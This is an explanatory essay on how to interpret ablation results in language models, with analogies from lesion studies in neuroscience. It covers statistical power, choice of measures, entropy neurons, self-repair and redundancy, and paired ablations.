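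Statistical power is especially low when several regions support one function. A patient who loses the function after damage to region B, with region A intact, looks like evidence that A doesn't matter. Moore, Demeyere and colleagues (2023) say in *Lesion mapping in neuropsychological research* that this makes null effects hard to interpret. They call 100 patients a comparatively small sample and suggest that more than 500 would be better.

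Interpretability researchers can collect far more data than that, and their measurements are less noisy. Ablating the same head on the same text gives essentially the same result every time, so the remaining uncertainty is about the effect on text they haven't tested.

### Infarcts that doctors called silent

An infarct is an area of tissue that has died because its blood supply failed. Brain scans often reveal infarcts in older people who have never had stroke symptoms, and doctors called these infarcts "silent". *Genetic and lifestyle risk factors for MRI-defined brain infarcts* reports that population studies find infarcts in 8% to 28% of participants. Most cause no obvious stroke, but the paper says they "cannot be considered silent or benign".

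In the Rotterdam Scan Study, Vermeer, Prins and colleagues scanned 1,015 people aged 60 to 90 who had no dementia or history of stroke, and found silent infarcts in 217 (*Silent Brain Infarcts and the Risk of Dementia and Cognitive Decline*, 2003). Over an average of 3.6 years, 30 participants developed dementia, including 14 of those with infarcts. After adjustment for age, sex and education, the rate of new cases was 2.26 times as high in people with infarcts as in those without (the hazard ratio). The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values compatible with the data, was 1.09 to 4.70.

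The choice of test mattered here too. People with infarcts declined no faster than people without them on the Mini-Mental State Examination, a short screening test for dementia. But they declined faster by 0.15 standard deviations (interval 0.02 to 0.27) on a combined score from more detailed tests.

This association doesn't prove that the infarcts caused the decline. Vermeer and colleagues acknowledge that infarcts might instead be a sign of a vulnerable brain or of vascular disease that does harm in other ways. The faster decline also occurred only in people who had developed new infarcts by the second scan. When the researchers adjusted for other damage visible on the first scan, the hazard ratio fell only slightly, to 2.03, but its confidence interval widened to 0.91–4.55, so the result was no longer significant.

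Other studies have found weaker associations. *Incidence and Prognostic Indicators of Dementia in Patients With Covert Brain Infarction*, published in March 2026, followed 630 people with such infarcts and found a hazard ratio of 1.34 (0.98 to 1.83). Most of that interval lies above 1, so the result does not show that the infarcts have no effect. AuntMinnieEurope's *MR scans may detect signs of early dementia in elderly* reports a ratio of 1.0 from another group of patients and says that this contradicts the Rotterdam result. But the interval ran from 0.3 to 3.7, so the study could not rule out the ratio of 2.26 found in Rotterdam.

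### Averages can hide a concentrated effect

In the Rotterdam data, the 148 people with silent infarcts showed almost no extra decline in memory on average (0.01 standard deviations). But the 20 who had infarcts in the thalamus, which is involved in memory, declined by 0.50 standard deviations more than people without infarcts. The average was small because the other 128 had no such decline.

The same thing happens when researchers average over tokens. The usual measure of a language model's error on a token is its loss, −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The unit is the nat. Suppose that ablating a head raises the loss by 0.5 nats on one token in 1,000, which cuts the probability of the right token by about 39%. On the other tokens, the loss changes slightly in either direction, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05.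 The mean loss then rises by only

0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005 nats

The affected tokens add a little to the overall spread, which becomes √(0.05² + 0.001 × 0.5²) ≈ 0.0524. The standard error of the mean over n independent tokens is 0.0524/√n, so the rise equals two standard errors when

n = (2 × 0.0524 / 0.0005)² ≈ 44,000

Even then, the observed rise has about a 50% chance of exceeding two standard errors. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 89,000 tokens. Tokens from the same document tend to resemble one another, so 44,000 tokens from a few long documents contain less information than 44,000 independent ones.

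Looking at individual tokens is much more efficient in this case. A sample of 5,000 would contain about five affected tokens, each with a change ten times the usual spread. The researcher could list the largest changes, look for something the tokens have in common, and test new text that shares it. The test needs new text because the largest changes in any sample will look large, even if they have no common cause.

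Real heads often have uneven effects. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that a head's direct effects tend to be significant on only a small share of tokens. They therefore examined each head on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. (The compensation they were studying also varied greatly from token to token.)

A median can hide even a huge effect if it occurs on only a few inputs. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, replaced the normalisation steps in GPT-2 models with fixed scaling and fine-tuned the models to adapt. For the largest model, the median loss on a varied collection of text was 1.09, compared with 1.01 for the original. The mean was 130, compared with 2.44, because the loss was huge on very few passages. Filtering out text with tokens absent from the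 fine-tuning data removed these failures, and the means were then almost the same, at 2.40 and 2.37.

### What zero cases in 10,000 can rule out

Sometimes a researcher checks every case individually and finds none that the ablation affects. If the true rate of affected cases is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest rate still compatible with this result, at the usual 95% level, is the one that makes the chance 5%:

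(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if ablation affects none of n tested prompts, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 3/n. With no affected case in 10,000 prompts, the rate could still be 0.03%, or 30,000 in 100 million requests. Ruling out a rate of one in a million would take about 3 million prompts with no affected case.

The calculation assumes that the test prompts are a random sample of the requests the model will receive in deployment. If 1% of real requests are in a language missing from the test set, and the ablation affects all of them, the true rate is at least 1%, over 30 times the calculated limit. Adding more prompts in the tested languages would never reveal this. The limit also doesn't cover deliberately chosen inputs, such as backdoor triggers.

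The limit also covers only the kind of change that the researcher checked for.

### Five measures of the same ablation

Suppose a model must choose between tokens A, B and C in 1,000 similar cases, and gives them logits of 2, 1 and 0 each time. A is correct in 735 cases and B in 265. Ablating a component doubles all the logits, to 4, 2 and 0, which raises the model's probability for A from 66.5% to 86.7%.

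| Measure | Intact | Ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 73.5% | 73.5% |
| Mean loss | 0.673 | 0.673 |
| Logit difference, A minus B | 1 | 2 |
| KL divergence from the intact model | 0 | 0.16 |
| Confidence minus accuracy | −7 points | +13 points |

This component looks inert when measured by accuracy or mean loss. Accuracy doesn't change because A remains the top answer. Mean loss doesn't change because the loss falls by 0.26 nats whenever A is correct and rises by 0.74 whenever B is correct, and in these proportions the changes cancel. The average absolute change, which ignores the sign, would be 0.39 nats.

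The logit difference does reveal the effect. It is useful when a task has one right answer and one obvious wrong answer, as in the sentences about Mary and John. But it compares only the two tokens the researcher picked, so it would miss a change in the probability of C that did not change the gap between A and B.

KL divergence is a good first measure for testing whether a component is inert, because it covers the whole output distribution and doesn't require knowing the right answers. It is also never negative, so changes on different inputs can't cancel out. If it is zero on an input, accuracy, loss and confidence are unchanged on that input. But it doesn't measure whether a change is harmful, and its average can be small even when a few values are large.

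A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers given a probability of 70% are correct about 70% of the time. Here, the intact model is somewhat underconfident, while the ablated model is overconfident, and its error is larger. Measuring calibration requires many cases with known answers, because it depends on how often the model is right across a set of answers.

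### Neurons that regulate confidence

Some real neurons in the last MLP layer of language models work much like the component in this example. They are called entropy neurons because they affect the entropy of the output, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible tokens. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how they work. In GPT-2, these neurons have unusually large output weights but add almost nothing to any particular logit.

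Entropy neurons act through the normalisation step, which computes the logits as (z / σ) · G · W. An entropy neuron adds a vector v to the stream z, but v points in a direction that the matrix W maps almost to zero, so v · G · W is close to zero. The addition still makes the stream larger, which raises σ to σ′ and shrinks all the logits to about σ/σ′ of their previous values. Their order stays the same, but the model becomes less confident.

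To test this, Stolfo and colleagues fixed individual neurons at their mean values in GPT-2 Small, once with σ free to change and once with σ held at its original value. They measured the average absolute change in loss over 25,600 tokens. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, holding σ fixed made no significant difference. For six entropy neurons, it removed much of the effect, and in some cases nearly all of it. Measuring only direct effects with σ fixed is a common shortcut, and it would have badly underestimated these neurons' effects. In Llama 2-7B, ablating entropy neurons changed the entropy of the output but rarely changed the top token.

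One of the GPT-2 neurons seems to act as a hedge, slightly increasing the loss when the model is right but preventing very large losses when the model is confidently wrong. Its effect is greatest on repeated text, where the model can predict the next token by copying. When Stolfo and colleagues repeated a passage of 100 tokens and stopped the neuron from rising above its average level in the first pass, entropy fell by up to 70%.

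Baroni and colleagues' models without normalisation provided another test of the explanation. In the original GPT-2 Medium, ablating each of the three strongest entropy neurons increased the loss. In the version without normalisation, ablating them had no effect, as the explanation predicts. Fine-tuning alone had weakened these neurons but not disabled them. On the web text used for fine-tuning, the model without normalisation had a lower loss than the original (2.76 against 2.81), but its calibration error rose from about 0.02 to 0.034. Baroni and colleagues suspect that the loss of these neurons is only part of the reason for this rise.

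Entropy neurons can sometimes affect the answer as well. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) gave models false statements followed by a prompt to repeat them, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". A model could copy "Italy", answer "France" from memory, or say something else. In Phi-1.5, ablating 12 entropy neurons turned 2.5% of the "something else" answers into copies, compared with 0.3% for random sets of 12 neurons. About 99.5% of the answers from memory still came from memory. The models always chose their top token, and shrinking all the logits by the same factor can't change which token that is, so these neurons must do more than rescale the logits uniformly.

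Entropy neurons also don't explain every difference in confidence. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that models had nearly the same entropy neurons before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, even though the models' confidence differed.

### Showing that an effect is small enough

Equivalence testing can show that an effect is smaller than a chosen limit, though no study can show that it is exactly zero. The researcher sets the limit, ε, in advance and then calculates a confidence interval for the effect. If the whole interval lies between −ε and +ε, the data support the claim that any effect is tolerable. The conventional test uses a 90% interval, which keeps the chance of wrongly declaring an effect tolerable to at most about 5%, and a 95% interval is stricter.

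The table shows the 95% intervals from two studies of the head that raises the mean loss by 0.0005 nats, assuming a tolerance of 0.001. Both studies happen to estimate the rise correctly.

| Tokens | Interval for the rise in mean loss | Significant change? | Within the tolerance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,400 | −0.0011 to 0.0021 | No | Not shown |
| 440,000 | 0.0003 to 0.0007 | Yes | Yes |

The smaller study finds no significant change, but it can't show that the component is inert. The larger one does find a significant change, which is tolerable on average. With enough text, almost any ablation will have a statistically significant effect, so significance alone is a poor guide to whether a component matters. Lorca-Puls and colleagues make a similar point about large patient samples, in which damage that explained only 3% of the variation could be significant. They recommend reporting effect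 sizes with intervals.

In the 2026 Rotterdam paper, people who had had a transient ischaemic attack, a brief episode of stroke-like symptoms, had a hazard ratio for dementia of 0.97, with an interval of 0.76 to 1.23. If doctors had agreed beforehand to tolerate any ratio between 0.75 and 1.33, this result would pass because its whole interval lies within that range. The ratio of 1.0 with an interval of 0.3 to 3.7 would not, although its central estimate is closer to no effect.

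The tolerance should depend on the use. An engineer who prunes a head might accept a rise of 0.01 nats in return for a faster model. An auditor needs more than a limit on the mean, because the head in the example would pass a limit of 0.001 nats despite its effect of 0.5 nats on one token in 1,000. The auditor could also limit large individual changes, for instance by requiring that fewer than one token in 10,000 change by more than 0.3 nats. By the rule of three, the auditor would need 30,000 independent tokens with no such change to support that claim, and the head in the example would produce about 30 such changes in a sample of that size.

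## Check whether other components compensate

An ablation can have almost no effect, even on the right inputs and with a precise measure, because the remaining components offset the loss. Compensation is also a common explanation for recovery from brain damage. But several processes can produce recovery, and most of them cannot occur in a network whose weights stay fixed.

### Remote effects and recovery in the brain

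Damage to one part of the brain can depress activity in an intact part connected to it. The neurologist Constantin von Monakow called this diaschisis, a term he first used in 1902, according to *A Discussion of a Case of Paradoxical Ipsilateral Hemiparesis*. *Mapping the Landscape of Diaschisis in Traumatic Brain Injury* describes types including crossed cerebellar diaschisis, in which damage to one side of the cerebrum lowers metabolism and blood flow on the opposite side of the cerebellum. *Excitatory-Inhibitory Homeostasis and Diaschisis* notes that the term originally meant a loss of excitability at a distance from the damage. Otchy and colleagues give a similar explanation for why HVC failed when finches suddenly lost Nif.

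At first, diaschisis makes the damaged area look more important than it is. When it wears off, the lost ability can return without another area taking over the damaged area's function. Von Monakow considered this a passive process. Recovery alone therefore doesn't show that anything has compensated.

Other changes build up over weeks or months. *Recovery after brain injury* (Nudo, 2013) describes rats in which nerve fibres from the intact hemisphere grew into the tissue around a stroke. Practice can also change the brains of healthy monkeys. Twelve days of picking food out of small wells enlarged the part of the motor cortex that moves the digits, while practice with a well big enough for the whole hand did not. Nudo also warns that much apparent recovery may come from doing the task in a different way. People who have had a stroke often lean the trunk forward to reach an object, so a test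 that records only whether the hand reached it would miss the remaining deficit.

Neuroscientists disagree about whether a brain area can acquire a new function after damage elsewhere. In *Against cortical reorganisation*, Makin and Krakauer (2023) argue that it cannot, and that recovery strengthens abilities the area already had. Their lead example comes from mice, whose cortex has a separate cluster of neurons, called a barrel, for each whisker. After experimenters destroyed one barrel, no more neurons in the neighbouring barrels responded to its whisker than before. Some neurons there had always responded to that whisker, but their responses became stronger than before only after the experimenters plucked the other whiskers, forcing the mouse to rely on that one.

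An experiment on newborn ferrets is harder for Makin and Krakauer to explain. Surgeons redirected fibres from the eyes into the auditory pathway, and the auditory cortex developed patches of neurons tuned to the orientation of lines, much like those in the visual cortex. The ferrets needed the auditory cortex to detect light through this pathway. Makin and Krakauer reply that the ferrets only had to detect light, which an area could do with its existing general-purpose processing. This reply explains how the ferrets detected light better than it explains why the tuned patches developed.

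### Compensation without learning

Whoever is right about the ferrets, these recoveries involve changes in the strength or layout of connections. An ordinary ablation changes no weights, so a later component can respond only to the change in its input, and it does so within the same run.

Later components can also perform worse after an ablation, which Rushing and Nanda call "downstream breakage". This resembles diaschisis, except that it never wears off, because the network doesn't adjust between runs.

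Since the weights are fixed, any capacity for self-repair must have existed before the ablation. The compensating component may have already been doing something in the intact model, or it may have been idle until another component failed. The first large study of self-repair found signs of both.

### The Hydra effect

After researchers noticed backup heads in a small model's name-completion circuit, McGrath and colleagues studied a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as a sportsman's name followed by "professionally plays the sport of". For each prompt, they measured every layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top answer. They then ablated each layer by replacing its outputs with those from other prompts, and measured the total effect.

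They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because ablating a layer removes its own contribution and may also disrupt later layers. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller. To find out why, they measured the direct effect of every later layer before and after the ablation. In one example, after they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the answer, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one.

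In the intact model, many late MLP layers lowered the logit of the top answer, an effect McGrath and colleagues call "erasure". After an attention layer that supported that answer was ablated, these MLP layers lowered the logit less, which also offset the ablation.

In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The response was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where the size of the lost direct effect accounted for 92% of the variation in the response. After early ablations, most of the response came from attention layers, but by layer 23 almost all of it came from MLP layers erasing less.

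### Two solutions to one equation

A toy equation separates the two responses. Let u be the input, let x be a component that normally equals u, and let the output be

y = x + f(x, u)

where f is a later component. McGrath and colleagues asked which functions f would keep y the same when x is set to 0. One solution is erasure, f = −x. Another is self-repair, in which f is 0 as long as x equals u, and u otherwise. With u = 3, the outputs are:

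| Later component | Intact (x = 3) | Ablated (x = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 3 − 3 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Self-repair | 3 + 0 = 3 | 0 + 3 = 3 |

In both rows, the ablation has a total effect of zero and a direct effect of −3. But x's contribution never reached the output in the erasure case, while in the self-repair case it made up the whole output until the ablation.

In practice, erasure is usually partial. In an example from Rushing and Nanda, one component adds x to a logit and a later one subtracts 0.7x in response, which leaves 0.3x. Removing the first component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. By the usual measure, the network has repaired 0.7x of the damage, although nothing has taken over the missing component's function.

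### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda looked for the same thing in single attention heads and on ordinary training text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. Their measure is

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token, and ablation replaces its output with one that adds about 0. The head's direct effect then falls by about 0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is about −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

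On average, many heads in the later layers of several models showed self-repair, though it was rarely complete. On single tokens, self-repair ranged from almost none of the head's direct effect to more than all of it, in which case the ablation improved the prediction. For one head in Pythia-410M, the direct effect was sizeable on many tokens but had no clear relationship with the change in the logit after ablation. A researcher therefore can't use an average repair rate, such as 70%, to work out a component's real contribution from its ablation effect on a particular prompt.

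Part of the repair came from the final normalisation. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream smaller, especially where the head agreed with the rest of the model. The model then divides by a smaller number, σ′ instead of σ, which enlarges all the logits. For a head with no later components except the normalisation, the change is

Δlogit = (σ/σ′ − 1) · logit + (σ/σ′) · ΔDE

where ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the head's direct effect falls by 0.5, and σ/σ′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, so normalisation alone has made up 0.19 of the lost 0.5. This can make the loss look smaller, but it can't return the right answer to first place.

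The replacement value also affects how often the residual stream shrinks. For one head in the last attention layer of Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest, the stream shrank on about 91% of tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Across many layers and models, normalisation restored about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as rough because they limited each token's share to between 0 and 100% to keep extreme values from dominating the average.

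Erasure explained another part of the compensation, and much of it came from a few MLP neurons. In Llama-7B, whose layers have 11,008 neurons each, the most helpful neuron in the last layer made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases tested. These neurons typically lowered the correct token's logit in the intact model and lowered it less after ablation. Different neurons did this on different text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens examined, so a list of "repair neurons" from one prompt would be of little use for another.

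### Is the repair already there?

*Every Ablation Is a Dose*, from October 2026, argues that apparent self-repair is a fixed influence that is already active in the intact model and usually opposes the removed signal. When ablation weakens the signal, the opposition weakens too. To test this, the researchers had four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judge paired statements as true or false. The statements in each pair differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two MLP neurons, which the researchers call the core, carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict.

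Instead of deleting the core, they set it to a series of strengths, λ. At λ = 1 it has its normal value for the statement, at −1 it has its value for the opposite statement, and at 0 it is halfway between. They then measured how much each of 81 later "directions" supported the right verdict. A direction here is a single neuron or another small unit that writes a fixed pattern to the residual stream. Their law is

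E(λ) = own + γλ

where E is the direction's support for the right verdict, "own" is its support when the core is neutral, and γ is how strongly it depends on the core. If γ is positive, the direction is a "relay", which passes the core's signal on. If γ is negative, it is a "counterweight".

A neuron in Mistral-7B has an "own" value of −0.393 and a γ of −0.398, so it lowers the right verdict's lead by about 0.79 in the intact model and by only 0.39 when the core is neutral. Someone comparing the two states would record a gain of 0.40 and might call it compensation, but the neuron lowers the lead in both.

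Of the 81 directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. The researchers fitted lines to measurements at strengths of 1, 0 and −1, then tested them at 0.5 and −0.5. The lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variation at these new strengths, depending on the model. Joining neighbouring measurements with straight segments predicted the new points better than the fitted lines did. So the response is smooth and roughly linear, with some curvature, and these directions began to respond before the core failed.

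The same approach mostly worked on GPT-2 Small's name-completion task with Mary and John, where other researchers had already identified the relevant heads. Ten of those heads come late enough to respond to the two main name-moving heads. Seven followed the law, all as counterweights. The strongest by far was a head already known to suppress whatever name the model is about to predict. Two of the other three barely responded. The third had a curved response, which became almost straight when the researchers also controlled the suppressing head.

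The title refers to the claim that every ordinary ablation sets the core to some strength λ, which the researcher usually doesn't know. Suppose a core neuron outputs 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false partner. The midpoint is 4, so replacing the output with 4 gives λ = 0. Replacing it with 0 gives λ = −4 on the true statement, far beyond the −1 that corresponds to the opposite answer. On the false statement it gives λ = +4, four times the normal signal. Zeroing this neuron would therefore push the model towards "false" in both cases instead of removing the information.

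### How far the challenge reaches

The evidence for counterweights is good on these tasks, but it does not rule out backup components. The paper defines a counterweight by its slope alone, and a component with a negative slope doesn't necessarily oppose the answer in the intact model. Another Mistral neuron in the paper's results has an "own" value of 0.095 and a γ of −0.093, so its support for the right verdict is almost zero while the core works normally and 0.095 when the core is neutral. This neuron counts as a counterweight, but it behaves like a backup because it looks idle in the intact model and helps when the main signal is missing.

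The paper also acknowledges limits. The main experiments cover one task at one answer position, and the researchers chose directions whose outputs favour or suppress words about truth and falsity. The law holds only while the core stays between its two natural values, and the response levels off beyond them. The results also do not rule out components elsewhere that have no connection with the core's signal until it disappears.

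*Every Ablation Is a Dose* found that, in three of the models, normalisation could explain at most 4.5% of the change in the later neurons that the researchers checked. Rushing and Nanda's figure was about 30%, but the two figures measure different things. The 30% is a share of a removed head's direct effect on ordinary text, while the 4.5% is a share of the change in a later neuron's contribution on the true-or-false task. The interventions also differ, because deleting a component usually shrinks the residual stream, whereas replacing its value with the one for the opposite answer doesn't necessarily do so. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* therefore says that its bound does not apply to deletion, and recommends controlling for normalisation when deleting components.

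A study from November 2026 measured several kinds of compensation in the same experiment. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, removed heads that retrieve the right name in the name-completion task. They split the outcome as

H = D − R − B − N

D is the direct contribution that the ablation removed, and H is the actual fall in the right name's lead over the wrong one. R is the reduction in suppression by a few known suppressing heads, B is the net change in all other heads and MLP layers, and N is the effect of normalisation. Removing ten heads from GPT-2 XL produced 0.97 logits of compensation, of which 0.32 came from reduced suppression and 0.51 from the net change in other heads and MLP layers. That leaves about 0.14 for normalisation.

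The largest share, B, came from components other than the known suppressing heads. B may still include more of the same kind of release, because it counts any MLP layer that merely erased less, so its size is only weak evidence that true backups matter most. The split shows where the compensation came from, but not whether those components were idle before the ablation.

### Why networks repair themselves

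Researchers have proposed several reasons for self-repair, but the evidence for all of them is incomplete. An early suggestion was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so trains the remaining parts to compensate. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary. They conjecture that training might sometimes break components by accident, with an effect similar to dropout's.

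Rushing and Nanda discuss the idea that each layer receives a draft of the answer and improves it. On this view, if several heads can do a job, the first one does it and leaves a signal that the job is finished. Without that head, the signal is missing and a later head does the job. In support, they found a head in GPT-2 Medium that contributed less when they added its own output to its input. Backup heads in the name-completion task also started to move names when they received the input that the main heads normally get. However, other components did not seem to compensate for the loss of some basic types of head, although this was only an informal observation.

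Counterweights may instead exist to correct overconfidence. In the smaller Pythia models that Gupta and colleagues tested, the right name's lead rose above its final value in the middle layers and then fell. In the two largest, the lead was highest at the end. The larger models also had less suppression, and so less to release after damage. During training, suppression broadly rose and fell with the excess lead, which fits the idea but doesn't prove it.

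Repair by normalisation does not have to serve a purpose, because it follows from dividing by a smaller number. Rushing and Nanda suspect that other cases of self-repair may also be side effects of putting a network into a state it was not trained for.

### What each account implies for an idle-looking component

Suppose removing head A lowers a logit by only 0.1, although A's direct effect on that logit is 1.0. The table uses made-up numbers to show three later components that could explain the gap. A's strength is 1 in the intact model and 0 when its signal is gone.

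| A's strength | A adds | A counterweight adds | A gradual backup adds | A sudden backup adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | −0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

With the counterweight, A's contribution is almost canceled in the intact model, and removing both components would lower the logit by only 0.1. It is reasonable to call A unimportant for this answer as long as the counterweight stays in place. If later training or pruning removed only the counterweight, the logit would rise by 0.9 because nothing would offset A's contribution. With either backup, A provides the whole contribution in normal use, and removing both components would lower the logit by 1.0, so it is wrong to say that A does nothing.

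Varying A's strength doesn't distinguish the counterweight from the gradual backup, because both have the same slope. They differ in their contribution in the intact model, which is −0.9 for the counterweight and 0 for the gradual backup. The sudden backup is distinguishable from both because, with it, halving A's strength would lower the logit by 0.5, five times as much as removing A completely.

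The component that seems idle could also be a backup itself. A backup's direct and total effects are both close to zero in the intact model, so ablating it alone doesn't reveal its function. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that known backup heads ranked near the bottom in ordinary ablation tests but near the top once the main heads were removed.

### How to check

The check that needs the least compute is to compare a component's direct effect with its total effect on each input. If the direct effect is large and the total effect is small, something has offset the loss. If both are small, compensation is still possible for a component in an early layer, because it acts mainly through later layers. The researcher should then check whether the later components' outputs change after the ablation.

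The next step is to repeat the ablation with later components frozen at their outputs from the intact run. Freezing all of them, including the normalisation, gives the direct effect, while freezing a few at a time shows which ones compensate. Gupta and colleagues did this after removing similar amounts of direct contribution from models of different sizes. The table gives the fall in the correct name's lead, in logits. A negative number means the ablation increased the lead.

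| Pythia model | Direct contribution removed | Nothing frozen | Backup heads frozen | Suppressing heads frozen too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the smallest model, an ordinary ablation would have made the retrieval heads look useless or slightly harmful. Freezing both groups revealed almost the whole loss. In the 12-billion-parameter model, most of the loss was visible without freezing anything. At least on this task, a null result from a small model needs more checking, and an engineer can't assume a larger model will tolerate the same damage.

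The 2.8B row shows a limitation of freezing. The fall reached 1.77, twice the contribution removed, because holding some heads fixed also changes what later components do. A frozen run is an artificial state, so it needs controls. Gupta and colleagues also froze heads that had responded little, and replaced normal outputs with identical copies to check the procedure.

Varying the strength of the intervention provides information that the other two checks don't. The researcher can choose two inputs that differ only in what the component is supposed to signal, move its output in steps from its value on one to its value on the other, and record what each later component contributes at every step. If a later component's contribution changes steadily from the first step, that suggests it responds to the first one all the time, while no change followed by a jump suggests that it switches on. The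 steps should stay between the two natural values, because a response beyond them may occur only in states the model never enters.

Comparing an ablation with a scrambled disturbance of the same size helps to show what the later components respond to. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* makes this comparison by shuffling the change that an ablation makes, which preserves its size but removes its relation to what the block had computed. If the same later components respond just as strongly to the shuffled change, they are probably reacting to disturbance in general, and their response is weak evidence of what the ablated component does.

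## Remove components together to find redundancy

Pure redundancy, unlike compensation, causes no change in the surviving components when one is removed, so a researcher has to remove both redundant components to find it. Neuroscientists have done the equivalent for decades by making lesions in pairs.

### Paired lesions in the brain

In monkeys, the frontal eye field, in the cortex, and the superior colliculus, in the midbrain, can each start a saccade, a quick jump of the eyes. Both connect directly to the brainstem circuit that moves the eyes, and electrically stimulating either one makes the eyes jump. In the studies that Bell and Bultitude review, monkeys that lost one area had only temporary trouble with saccades, but those that lost both had lasting trouble. If the experimenters had destroyed only one area per animal and waited before testing, they could have concluded that neither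 area mattered.

A later experiment counts against reading this as two independent circuits, either of which can take over at any moment. The experimenters numbed the superior colliculus with lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, and then stimulated the frontal eye field. In about half the cases no saccade followed, and in the rest the eyes landed in unusually variable places. The surviving area apparently needs time to reorganise before it can compensate. A network with fixed weights can't reorganise, so any compensation has to come from a fallback that is already there.

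The brain also sometimes has a backup that works immediately. In a 2016 experiment by Li and colleagues, described by Hu and colleagues, mice had to wait before responding. During the wait, activity in a motor area on both sides of the brain predicted the coming movement. When the experimenters briefly silenced one side, this activity shifted but recovered soon after the silencing ended. When they silenced both sides, it had not recovered by the end of the wait. Evidently, either side could maintain the movement plan, and the undisturbed side could restore the other through the connection between them.

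Removing two structures also raises the risk of damaging something else. In another case from Bell and Bultitude's review, monkeys had mild trouble recognising objects after losing either the amygdala or the hippocampus, and serious trouble after losing both. This did not show that the two structures shared the job, because the surgeon had to damage the neighbouring rhinal cortex to remove both by suction. Later lesions of the rhinal cortex alone caused a similar deficit, and toxin injections that destroyed the amygdala and hippocampus but spared the rhinal cortex caused none.

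How the damage is spread matters as well as how much there is. Schapiro, McClelland and colleagues, in *Why Bilateral Damage Is Worse than Unilateral Damage to the Brain*, consider the anterior temporal lobes, which support knowledge of what words and objects mean. Patients who had lost one of these lobes completely scored close to normal on standard tests of comprehension. Patients with partial shrinkage of both lobes did much worse, although the total loss of tissue was roughly comparable. (Harder tests did find a mild deficit after one-sided surgery, and those patients took two to three times as long as healthy people even on simple questions.)

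Schapiro and colleagues trained a network to link the names and features of 48 objects. The network had two halves, with dense connections within each half and sparse connections between them. Here too, damaging both halves was worse than damaging one, even when the total amount of damage was the same. They explain that damage both weakens and distorts a half's signal, so the intact half dominates when only one is damaged, but two distorted signals contribute equally when both are.

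In a made-up example, an intact half gives 10 points to "dog", the right answer, and 2 to "cat". Destroying the other half leaves the score at 10 to 2. Damaging both halves by 50% might leave each giving 3 points to "dog" and 4 to "cat", so "cat" wins 8 to 6. In ablation studies, sets with the same number of components are therefore not necessarily comparable. Removing all 12 heads in one layer could do less harm than removing six from each of two layers that share a task.

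### Reading a joint effect

Let D(a) be the fall in performance after removing component a alone, and D(a, b) the fall after removing both a and b. The interaction between them is

I = D(a, b) − D(a) − D(b)

The table gives four simple arrangements, with invented values.

| Arrangement | D(a) | D(b) | D(a, b) | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and b work independently | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Either one is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
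| The function needs both | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| b causes harm once a is gone | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

A positive interaction suggests redundancy or a backup. The two components need not resemble each other. Biologists call it degeneracy when different structures can support the same function, as the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus do for saccades. A search for components similar to the first would miss a degenerate partner.

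The last row shows what neuroscientists call the Sprague effect. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, describe it as occurring when one lesion disrupts a behaviour and a second lesion, in a different region, partly or completely restores it. After the first lesion, the damaged region looks necessary, but the animal can perform the behaviour at least partly without it once the second region is also damaged. One explanation is that the second region was interfering with another pathway that could already support the behaviour.

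The Sprague effect also limits what a joint null result can show. In the last row, removing a alone is harmful, but removing a and b together changes nothing. If removing a group of components together changes nothing, the model can do without the whole group, but removing only some of its members may still do harm.

### The circuit that completes a name

The best-studied case of redundancy in a language model comes from a name-completion task in GPT-2 Small, which *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) calls indirect object identification (IOI). In one example, a sentence says that Mary and John went to the store and ends with "John gave a drink to". The model should complete it with "Mary", the indirect object. Over 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56.

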